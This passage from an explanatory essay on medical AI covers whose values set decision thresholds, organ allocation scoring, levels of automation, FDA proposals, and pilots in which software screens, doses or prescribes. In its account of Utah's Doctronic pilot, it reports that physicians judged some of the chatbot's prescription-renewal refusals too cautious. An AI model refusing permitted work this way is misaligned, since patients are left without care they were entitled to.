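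The argument does not depend on the software making mistakes, so it is hard to answer by improving the software. It is less convincing for screening as a public service, because each extra woman called back takes an appointment that someone else could have used. If every patient could lower the threshold for being called back, the women with the most suspicious scans might wait longer. Patients have the strongest claim to set the threshold when both kinds of error mainly affect them.

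The formula is also useful for checking any setting meant to represent a patient's values. Stanford HAI suggests that developers might tune an algorithm to a threshold of 90% or higher for someone averse to treatment. A 90% threshold implies that a needless procedure is nine times as bad as a missed cancer. Some people, such as a patient near the end of life, may feel that way, but most people who say "keep me out of hospital" probably don't.

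### Patients who can't give a ratio

One objection is that hardly anyone knows whether they consider a missed cancer 9 or 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy. Birch and the others accepted much of this, noting that the wording of a questionnaire can change the answers and that many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, which is finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble. Some patients have no settled preference.

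*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes decades of attempts to measure such preferences. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living for some years in poor health and a gamble that offers the same years in good health but carries a risk of death. The interviewer changes the risk until the person has no preference between the two. Someone who would accept a 10% risk of death, but no more, values life in poor health at 0.9 on a scale where death is 0 and good health is 1. In the time trade-off, a person says how many years of life they would give up to be well. If eight healthy years seem as good as ten with the illness, the illness scores 0.8. Yu and colleagues point out that these methods take a lot of time, that the answers depend on how the questions are framed, and that they can miss what people feel when the decision is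 real. Surveys of the public are cheaper, but a patient may disagree with the average.

Fortunately, a doctor rarely needs the exact ratio. At 8%, the break-even ratio is 92 to 8, or 11.5. The patient only has to judge whether finding one cancer three months sooner is worth more or less than 11 or 12 needless biopsies. Most people will find that easier if the doctor describes what a biopsy involves, how often a lung collapses and what a three-month delay could mean. Trying a range of ratios also shows when the question is worth asking:

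| A missed cancer is this many times as bad as a needless biopsy | Threshold | Risk of 3% | Risk of 8% | Risk of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | Wait | Wait | Biopsy |
| 9 | 10% | Wait | Wait | Biopsy |
| 19 | 5% | Wait | Biopsy | Biopsy |
| 49 | 2% | Biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy |

At 30%, all four ratios lead to a biopsy, so a rough idea of the patient's wishes is enough. At 8%, ratios that ordinary people might hold lead to different answers, so a careful conversation is worth the time. Uncertainty about the prediction makes that conversation worthwhile in more cases. Birch and the others suggested that software trained on little or unrepresentative data should give a range instead of one figure. A range of 4% to 15% would include both patients' thresholds, so the formula alone could not settle whether either of them should have a biopsy.

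Some patients will still prefer not to say. The software then needs a sensible default, which the hospital should choose openly and any patient can override.

### Net benefit and decision curves

A hospital that is choosing a program faces the same problem for thousands of patients whom it has not met. Net benefit is a way to compare programs at a given threshold. It counts the cancers a program finds and subtracts its false alarms, after converting them into the same unit:

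net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

In this formula, n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. The last fraction equals H divided by B, from the rule above.

Suppose a hospital tests a program on 1,000 patients with nodules, 80 of whom have cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the program flags 70 of the cancers and 230 harmless nodules. Nine needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found, so the program scores 70 − 230/9, or about 44 per 1,000 patients. That is as good as finding 44 cancers with no needless biopsies. Giving everyone a biopsy scores 80 − 920/9, or about −22, and giving nobody a biopsy scores zero. A rival program that flags 74 cancers and 420 harmless nodules scores only about 27, even though it finds more cancers.

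Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the decision curve in 2006. It repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds and plots the results alongside lines for treating everyone and treating no one. If one program has the highest line from 3% to 15%, the hospital can choose it without knowing each patient's exact threshold within that range. Yu and colleagues describe decision curves as a way to evaluate predictive models without asking people for explicit values. The hospital still makes a value judgement when it picks the range, but that judgement can be much less precise.

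Net benefit helps a hospital choose a program, but it doesn't settle whether an individual patient should have the biopsy. It also counts only two kinds of error, so a program might score well on it and still make other patients wait by filling the biopsy list.

### Several goals at once

Many treatments involve more than two outcomes. Developers usually combine them in a weighted sum, multiplying each outcome by a number for its importance and adding up the results. One of the sepsis rewards used this method to penalize intense treatment.

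Before anyone sets the weights, software can discard any option if another does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The options that remain are called the Pareto frontier. If one drug cures more people than another and has milder side effects, nobody who cares about those two things has a reason to take the other, whatever their priorities. If it cures more people but has worse side effects, both drugs stay on the list and the choice depends on values.

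Weighted sums can miss some of these options. Suppose one treatment scores 10 on the first goal and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. None of them beats another on both goals. But the third never has the highest weighted sum, because for any weights that add up to 1, it scores 4 and one of the others scores at least 5. A system that searches only by changing the weights would never show it to a patient who wants some improvement on both goals.

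### Antibiotics for urinary infections

Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, applied these ideas to urinary tract infections. A doctor usually has to prescribe at once, but the laboratory needs several days to grow the bacteria and test which drugs work. Broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act on many kinds of bacteria, are more likely to work, but heavy use of them breeds resistant bacteria, which harms future patients.

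The researchers used 15,806 samples from 13,682 women at two Boston hospitals between 2007 and 2016. They trained their software on the samples from before 2014 and tested it on 3,941 later ones. It chose among two first-line drugs (nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole) and two broad-spectrum drugs that doctors are supposed to keep in reserve (ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin). The laboratory had tested every sample against all four, so the researchers knew whether the bacteria resisted each drug, including those the woman never took. Records of sepsis treatment, by contrast, show only what followed the dose a patient received.

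For each drug, the software calculated a weighted sum:

reward = ω × (1 if the drug works) + (1 − ω) × (1 if the drug is first-line)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software picks a broad-spectrum drug only if that raises the chance of success by more than (1 − ω)/ω. The gain must exceed about 14 percentage points when ω is 0.88, and about 9 when ω is 0.92. If a woman's infection has an 82% chance of responding to the best first-line drug and a 94% chance of responding to ciprofloxacin, she gets the first-line drug when ω is 0.88 and ciprofloxacin when ω is 0.92, so the choice of weight alone changes her treatment.

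Instead of choosing ω, Boominathan and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of many values and proposed to let users pick from the set. They tried three ways of building the policies, with similar results. Two policies from one of these methods show the range:

| | Women given a drug their infection resisted | Women given a broad-spectrum drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, 2014–16 | 11.9% | 33.6% |
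| Policy that favours cure | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Policy that spares broad-spectrum drugs | 10.7% | 0.9% |

Both policies did better than the doctors on both goals, so these two measures gave no reason to prefer the doctors' choices. Neither policy is better than the other on both. For every 1,000 women, the first gives 18 more an effective drug straight away but uses about 295 more broad-spectrum courses, or roughly 16 for each extra woman. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm 16 courses do to people who will fall ill later. The software can report this ratio, but no one can tell from the laboratory results whether to accept it.

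An earlier system had only one goal, which was to pick the drug with the lowest predicted chance of resistance. It rarely chose a drug that failed, but almost all the drugs it prescribed were broad-spectrum, so Boominathan and colleagues considered the system useless in practice.

They also trained versions that could leave a case to the doctor. When the software left 45% of cases to doctors, its choices in the remaining cases failed 2.0 percentage points less often than the doctors' choices had. When it left 85%, the gap grew to 3.1 points, so the software had learned to make the decision in cases where doctors did worst.

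These results all come from old records and account only for laboratory resistance and the type of drug. A policy got full credit for a drug even if the patient was allergic to it, and doctors may have had good reasons, such as an allergy, for some of their apparent mistakes. The study also left open who should pick from the set. The patient suffers if the first drug fails, while resistance mostly harms other people. If each patient chose ω for herself, most would presumably set it close to 1.

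### Who gets a donated liver

Donated organs make conflict between patients' interests unavoidable. The British Liver Trust explains that there are not enough livers for everyone who needs one, and that several people may match the same organ. Until 2018, the United Kingdom offered most livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre then chose a patient by estimated need. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe this system in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, the transplant service's own evaluation of the system that replaced it.

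The service, NHS Blood and Transplant, had set up a working group in 2013 to compare other ways of offering livers. Simulations tested three principles, which *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* lists as need, utility and benefit. Roughly, need favours the person who would die soonest without a transplant, utility favours the one who would live longest with it, and benefit favours the one who would gain the most time. In the simulations, benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life overall. The service adopted it in March 2018.

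The resulting Transplant Benefit Score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. One statistical model predicts how long the patient would survive on the waiting list, and another predicts survival after a transplant of that particular liver. The score is the second prediction minus the first, over five years. For livers from donors whose brain has died, the service ranks patients by this score and offers the liver to those at the top by name. Transplant centres still choose the recipients of livers from donors whose heart has stopped.

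The five-year limit affects who gets a liver. Suppose a 60-year-old would live, on average, 1.9 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.4 with one, for a score of 2.5. A 30-year-old with the same disease might live 3.2 years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, for a score of 1.5. The liver goes to the older patient, even though the younger one might have lived another 30 years with it, because the score excludes years after the fifth.

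The figures in that example are invented, but a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* found the same pattern in the real algorithm, with predicted benefit increasing with age. Some older patients who were not ill enough to join the waiting list would have outranked many younger patients with severe disease. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient charities, quotes this result and says that the scheme's designers used five years because they had little longer-term data at the start. If so, they did not intend to favour older patients.

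A longer time horizon would help younger patients, though perhaps less than expected. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, published in January 2026, compared people who had a transplant with people who didn't. The average survival gain was 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69 and 3.7 years from 70. The youngest gained less than the middle groups partly because they lived longer without a transplant. The averages also count survival only up to a fixed follow-up time, which probably understates the gain for the young, and transplant recipients may have differed from the others in ways that affect survival.

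The charities also found the weights in the score unclear, wanted independent experts to review the calculation, and objected that the score counts only survival. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, had become too ill to work or do much besides sleep on the sofa, and another had made a plan for suicide. The score counts two years in that state the same as two good years. The service does reserve some livers for people with "variant syndromes", less common reasons for needing a transplant, such as unbearable itching from liver disease. About 10% of the livers go to this group by a random draw. A quota like this protects an interest that is hard to put into a score, but someone still has to decide how large the quota should be.

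### How the transplant service responded

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years of the scheme and that survival after transplant did not get worse. The later figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025. In the years since, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%, though the pandemic disrupted some of those years. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

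By 2019, the service's monitoring committee was worried about how few livers were being offered to people with liver cancer, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. The service updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 it removed the effect of whether the patient was in hospital. It then set up a wider review and asked patients and the public for their views.

The draft report of that review accepted much of the criticism. According to *NLOS*, the September 2025 response from the charity PSC Support, the report recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable. It proposed a need-based score that included quality of life, although it acknowledged that nobody yet has a validated way to measure this in people waiting for a liver. It also called for an appeals process and a tool for calculating a patient's score. PSC Support represents people with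 primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. The charity welcomed the proposals but complained that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. It also wanted centres to keep choosing, for now, who receives the livers allocated outside the national score, because doctors had used that freedom to help patients whom the score disadvantaged.

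Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead putting it into practice. Rowe co-wrote the critical study of age. The scheme therefore entered 2026 with a redesign coming, while NHS Blood and Transplant's allocation policy, in force since October 2025, still relied on transplant benefit.

### Who may set the weights

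The patient with the nodule can set the ratio because the patient will live with either mistake. Patients waiting for a liver can't set the weights that decide who gets one, since each would understandably choose the weights that put them first. The score's developers have no better claim, because knowing how to predict survival gives them no special authority on whether ten years for one person matter more than two years for each of five others.

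Asking everyone affected doesn't settle the matter by itself. Yu and colleagues note that voting is inherently limited as a way to find a group's preferences. Suppose a third of the public ranks need first, then benefit, then quality of life. Another third ranks benefit first, then quality of life, then need. The rest rank quality of life first, then need, then benefit. Two thirds then prefer need to benefit, two thirds prefer benefit to quality of life, and two thirds prefer quality of life to need. Whichever criterion the service puts first, a majority would prefer a different one.

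A public body therefore has to decide. An advisory group developed the British liver rules and discussed the principles with patient groups every year, but patients still couldn't see how much each factor counted. In the United States, UNOS's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2021) gave the relative weights their own section, and the proposal went through public comment before it reached the board. Publishing the weights is better because people can then debate them directly instead of having to work them out from who gets an organ.

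Rules also need a way to change when they turn out badly. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children waiting for a heart would get much higher priority for hearts from adult donors, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Children had been waiting five times longer than adults, and doctors and families had pressed for the change. Such pressure can correct a mistake, but it works best for patients with articulate supporters. Regular reviews and a right of appeal are fairer to patients without them.

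The same division of responsibility applies to ordinary hospital care, where scarcity is less visible. If biopsy appointments are scarce, the hospital should decide in advance who gets priority and publish the rule. A doctor who quietly raises one patient's threshold to save a slot is rationing care, and the patient will probably mistake the advice for a medical judgement. Family interests, by contrast, can belong in the patient's own ratio, because a patient may give great weight to the strain on a partner who would have to provide care at home. The doctor should not add that strain on the family's behalf without telling the patient.

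## Deciding whether the system advises or decides

Once a hospital knows what a system optimises and whose interests the system leaves out, the hospital can decide how much of the work to hand over. It can usually hand over some tasks and keep others. For example, software can search every scan without human help while the patient still chooses the treatment.

### Four functions and ten levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that machines can take over into four functions. Designers can automate each of them to a different degree, as the lung nodule software shows:

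| Function | Mostly human | Mostly automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A radiologist searches the scan | Software finds and measures the nodules |
| Analysing it | A doctor estimates the risk of cancer | Software calculates a risk of 8% |
| Selecting an action | Doctor and patient choose between another scan and a biopsy | Software picks another scan |
| Carrying it out | A clerk books the scan | Software books it and sends the letter |

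People often combine these functions with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in the 1970s. Near the bottom, the computer lists the options, narrows them down or suggests one. At level five, it acts if a person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. From level seven upwards, it acts first and informs people afterwards, if at all.

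For a hospital, the step from level five to level six matters most, because that is where the software goes from advising to deciding. If a busy doctor overlooks the message at level five, the software's choice isn't carried out, but at level six it is. A doctor who approves everything at level five without reading it has in effect handed over the decision too.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge automation first by how it affects people's performance, then by its reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the researcher Kaber that models like Parasuraman's may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. A hospital can therefore use the four functions to record what it is handing over to the system, but not to predict what its staff will do next.

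### The FDA's two axes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, suggested a simpler scale in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. The paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers software built on generative AI, such as language models. One axis of the scale has four levels of activity, which Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) lists as non-directive, action directing, action taking with supervision by a health professional, and fully autonomous. The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe.

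In an example that MedTech Dive takes from the paper, software that scores a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke would be non-directive, while software that advises starting a statin would be action directing. Fully autonomous systems can also differ greatly in risk. One that prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat could do less damage than one that starts thrombolysis, a drug treatment that dissolves the clot in a stroke but can cause bleeding in the brain.

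None of this is policy. The FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. Guidance could be years away, because the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance documents years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent in hundreds of comments when the comment period closed in October.

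The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers, supported the two axes in its comment but complained that nobody could place a device on them consistently. The FDA does say that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive, but the Chamber also wanted positive criteria, with worked examples. It feared that the rules would change sharply between neighbouring boxes, which would tempt companies to design a product around the boundary instead of the risk. It also asked the FDA to count errors in both directions, since software can send healthy people to hospital or keep ill people away.

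Two law firms found other gaps. Covington noted that the paper doesn't settle which software counts as a medical device, how much evidence each box would require, or how the boxes relate to the three existing risk classes for devices. Lenz objected that developers can't set a pass mark for a product until they have specified what it should do, and the paper doesn't help them do this for software whose outputs vary. The Chamber's members would gain from lighter rules, but a hospital also needs the missing criteria to decide on a system's role.

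Another problem with using the axes to assign a role is that they measure the harm from an incorrect output, but software can estimate the risk of cancer correctly and still recommend the wrong thing, such as a biopsy for the frail 72-year-old with heart failure.

### Conditions for a decisive role

Together, the FDA's axes, the responses to them and the earlier arguments about hidden values suggest five conditions for letting a system decide:

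- The people affected agree on the goal.
- The objective leaves out little that they value.
- Someone would notice an error in time to undo it.
- The case falls within the population in which researchers tested the system.
- The patient can easily reach a human with the power to change the outcome.

Other patients also have to agree on the goal if pursuing it could leave them worse off. Agreement isn't enough, because people can agree that longer survival is good but disagree about what they would give up for it. So a hospital also has to check what the objective leaves out.

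Errors have to be found before they do lasting damage, which depends partly on who examines the patient next. A specialist soon discovers a wrong referral, but a wrong "all clear" may stay hidden for years because nobody examines the patient again.

The system may decide a case only if the patient belongs to the population it was tested on, so a good trial in adults doesn't justify letting it decide for a child. The software, or the staff who use it, must be able to recognise patients outside that population and pass their cases on. A telephone line to someone who can only read out the result doesn't count as human contact.

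When people disagree about the goal, a narrow task can sometimes justify letting the system decide, but high accuracy can't. The booking system that automatically gives every nodule below 10% another scan in three months fails the test, since a patient at 8% may reasonably want a biopsy. At a risk of 1%, though, a patient would want a biopsy only if they thought a missed cancer was more than 99 times as bad as a needless biopsy. The hospital could let the software book scans for these low-risk patients, as long as the letter explains how to ask for something else.

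Sometimes nobody has time to deliberate. When a heart stops pumping because of a chaotic rhythm, the chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth for each minute without a shock. An implanted defibrillator detects the rhythm and delivers the shock by itself, and almost everyone who has one wants it to. Patients can still deliberate in advance, and those near the end of life can have the shocks switched off.

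Urgency alone doesn't justify automating a decision. Thrombolysis is also urgent, but no one can take the drug back once it has caused a bleed. A system should act without waiting for a doctor only if the delay would probably do more harm than the system's extra mistakes. For a stroke, it may be better to automate the gathering and analysis of information, so that the doctor has the scan, the likely diagnosis and the reasons against treatment within a minute or two.

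### Retinal screening

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness. It often causes no symptoms while it is still treatable, so people with diabetes need regular checks, which many miss. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first system to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

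Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American clinics. They compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre that used more detailed images. Among the 819 people whose results they could analyse, the software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have disease that severe, it would miss about 13 cases and refer about 84 people unnecessarily.

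The system comes close to meeting all five conditions. Almost everyone wants to keep their sight, and a referral commits the patient only to an eye examination. The disease usually develops slowly, so if the patient returns for the next yearly test, it has a good chance of catching a missed case. However, patients need a warning that the software looks only for diabetic retinopathy, because someone who mistakes a negative result for a full eye check may leave glaucoma untreated.

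A later trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024), supports using such systems more widely. It randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either an AI test at their diabetes clinic or the usual referral to an eye doctor. All of the AI group had an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the others. But only 64% of those with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye specialist. A system can decide who gets a referral, but the clinic still has to help patients keep the appointment.

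### Insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to replace it day and night. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes and an algorithm adjusts the dose from a pump. Some of these algorithms are simpler than what most people now call AI. The dose may change up to 288 times a day, and no doctor or patient could approve each change.

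In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown and colleagues (2019) gave 112 people an automated insulin system and 56 people a glucose sensor with an ordinary pump. The automated group's time in the target range, 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood, rose from 61% to 71% of the day, while the other group's stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose, but one person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

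Patients and doctors broadly agree on the goal of keeping glucose in range. That goal leaves out the nuisance of alarms and wearing the equipment, but users can judge that for themselves and stop using the system. They also still make some of the decisions, such as whether to enter a meal into the pump or set a higher target before exercise.

Insulin dosing is only partly reversible. Nobody can remove insulin from the body, but the sensor shows falling glucose within minutes, the pump can stop, and the user can eat something sweet. The system is safe enough to act alone because it makes small changes and measures their effects, unlike a system that chooses one large dose. Doctors usually advise pregnant women to keep their glucose between 63 and 140, so evidence that the algorithm keeps it below 180 in other people is not enough to give it control in pregnancy.

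### How many radiologists read a mammogram

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, AI gave each scan in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The AI therefore decided how many radiologists read each scan, while radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

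Interim results showed 44% fewer readings in the AI group. In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and both methods correctly cleared the same proportion of healthy women. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, were 12% less common with AI. That difference could easily have been due to chance, but the results ruled out a substantial increase, which was the trial's main aim.

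The software mostly decides how to use the hospital's scarce radiologist time. Every woman still has a human reader, and the test measures what matters to her, whether screening misses a cancer. The number of cancers detected would have been a poor measure on its own. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. The extra cancers included early ones confined to the milk ducts, so some may be overdiagnosed, and nobody can tell which.

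The results support only this role for the software. Letting low-risk scans go without any radiologist would save even more work, but a radiologist read every scan in the trial, so the results can't show how many cancers the software would have missed alone. The trial also tested only one AI system in one country's screening programme, with radiologists who were used to reading scans in pairs.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

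Utah has gone further by letting software prescribe. A state office can temporarily suspend particular rules for a company testing a new use of AI. In January 2026 the office allowed Doctronic's chatbot to renew prescriptions that a doctor had written. Patients can get another 30, 60 or 90 days of about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

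Doctronic's physicians reviewed the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals, so for every 100 requests, the software would have renewed about two that neither physician thought ready. It declined to renew 28, and physicians considered about nine of those refusals too cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for the company, so Utah has begun an independent review.

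Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more renewals. Moving the threshold this way would reduce needless refusals but probably allow more unsafe renewals. The 91% figure describes the old setting and wouldn't apply to the extra approvals, so full review should start again for those cases.

Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) disputes that renewing a prescription is low risk. A doctor may need to judge whether the patient's condition has changed, a blood test is overdue or side effects have appeared. Patients will complain about a wrongly refused renewal, but a wrongly granted one can go unnoticed because a chat can't measure blood pressure. The condition about noticing errors is therefore easier to meet for a skin cream than for a drug that can slowly damage the kidneys.

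The amount of review for each drug therefore matters, and accounts of the pilot differ on it. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes live review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, describes live review for the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If only 250 live reviews were spread across all 190 or so drugs, doctors would check little more than one renewal per drug live, on average. Reviewing 250 renewals in each class would provide much better evidence.

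Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and in April the board called for its immediate suspension. The state defended its vetting and set up a joint working group with the board. Officials involved board members earlier in developing the next pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

That pilot, from Nolla Health, began in October and lets software issue a patient's initial prescription. Adults with mild or moderate acne answer questions and scan their face. The software can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and patients with severe acne go to a doctor, as do those who don't improve. Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, sets out three stages of review:

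| Stage | Who checks the prescriptions | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each one before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. After the hundredth patient, the software goes from level five on the ten-level scale, where it needs approval before it acts, to about level seven, where it acts and people find out later. It then makes the decisions, even if its advice stays the same.

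Acne meets most of the conditions. Patients want clearer skin, weekly check-ins should reveal a bad reaction, and they can message a physician at any time without paying extra. Review can wait up to a week because the wrong cream seldom does lasting harm in that time. But doctors advise against some acne creams in pregnancy, so the software must ask about pregnancy. The company also earns money from subscriptions, so unlike its patients, it has a financial reason to prescribe.

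The safety targets are less demanding than they sound. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 such patients it could still be as high as 0.6%. These figures come from a standard rule of thumb that three divided by the number of patients is the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no events. Doctors already know from decades of use that acne creams rarely cause serious harm, so the pilot doesn't have to prove this on its own. A new or more dangerous drug would need far more patients before anyone relaxed the checks.

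A high agreement rate is also limited evidence, as it was for Watson. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the approach looks promising for urinary tract infections too. Patients could be just as happy with a quick prescription there, and physicians might agree with it, but neither satisfaction nor agreement would measure the harm that antibiotic resistance does to people who aren't using the app.

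### Late-stage chemotherapy

Suppose a system recommends another round of chemotherapy to someone whose lung cancer has spread and no longer responds to the first drugs. It predicts, correctly, that people like this patient live two months longer on average with treatment. The patient would spend much of that time at the hospital, tired and sick, but wants to be at home for a daughter's wedding in five weeks.

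The system is unsuited to deciding here because patients have different goals. Some want every possible week, while others would trade some weeks for feeling well, and neither group is mistaken. An objective based on survival leaves out nausea, a wedding the patient hopes to attend, and the strain on whoever drives them to appointments. A developer could add quality of life to the objective, but would then have to choose how many good days make up for a lost month, and only the patient can make that choice.

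Errors would also be hard to notice. If the patient dies after six bad weeks of treatment, no one can restore those weeks or observe how they would have gone without treatment. Chemotherapy trials tend to recruit fitter people, so the prediction may not hold for a frail patient.

*Chemotherapy Use, Performance Status, and Quality of Life at the End of Life* (Prigerson et al., 2015) followed 312 people with end-stage cancer. Among those who could still move about and do light work, chemotherapy was associated with worse quality of life in the last week of life. The study was observational, so patients who chose chemotherapy may have differed in other ways from those who did not. Still, it suggests that being strong enough for treatment is a poor reason to assume that treatment will help.

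The patient has days to think, so urgency doesn't justify letting the system decide. Having a doctor phone the patient afterward doesn't justify it either, because the system has already made the choice they were supposed to discuss. The system can still do much of the information gathering and analysis. It could estimate survival with and without treatment and the chance of a hospital stay before the wedding, and leave the choice to the patient and doctor.

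### A licence for software

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) proposes a license, somewhat like the one states give doctors, for autonomous systems, meaning those that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. The article, published in *JAMA* at the end of April, builds on an earlier proposal in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025).

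Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, a health policy institute, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The system would first have to match the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the American medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision at the clinic, as a junior doctor does, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence for specific tasks in that setting. The licence might allow it to take histories and recommend next steps, for instance, but not to prescribe without a clinician. It would last a year or two, with monitoring throughout.

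Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight to run the scheme, funded by fees from developers. Federal certification would bind the states, though they could still regulate matters such as supervision. Bergman argues for autonomy because software that helps doctors work faster is still limited by the number of doctors, and pushing them to see more patients may worsen burnout. Patients who now wait weeks or drive for hours could use a licensed system instead, which would hand over anything serious or outside its scope.

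Some doctors reject the aim. In Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says physicians have to stay in the loop for now. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August essay that Emanuel co-wrote with investors, reports that the American College of Physicians wants AI limited to a supportive role, but predicts that AI alone will probably do better than doctors with AI at the thinking parts of medicine. Whether human review makes care more accurate is a separate dispute, and even if it didn't, the chemotherapy patient would still have a reason to make the choice.

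Other objections concern the comparison with doctors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce criticised the FDA's similar idea of testing "competency" because the word suggests a general, human-like ability. It preferred to test specific tasks and find out where a system is unreliable. This is a fair point against the exams, which language models passed years ago. A person who passes them has also practised with patients for years, and their abilities don't change overnight, as software's can after an update. Public Citizen wants companies to avoid any marketing that implies a professional licence. Patients might reasonably take a licence to mean that the software has a doctor's duties and judgement.

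Rittenberg (2025), in an editorial on the earlier proposal, supported the search for a flexible system but found that critical details were missing. The later version fills some of these gaps with an exam standard, a renewal period and a federal office, but it leaves the pass mark for supervised work to a later process involving professional bodies and others. AI health companies are lobbying for a single national licence, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*, and Bressman warned states against letting them set the terms.

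The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would license informational and autonomous systems separately and sort conditions by risk, from preventive to critical. It would also forbid rules that protect human practitioners' incomes. Bergman, by contrast, would steer states away from certifying clinical competence. If standards differ between states, a developer could start wherever the test is easiest, but state trials produce evidence while Congress does nothing.

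The supervised period and the narrow scope are the strongest parts of the proposal, since they test the system where it will be used. A scope such as "routine primary care" would still be too broad, because it covers both a repeat cholesterol test and the decision to start a drug the patient will take for life. Patients disagree much more about the second. A licence could avoid this problem by listing the decisions a system may make and requiring it to hand over decisions that depend on the patient's values.

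### Widening and narrowing a role

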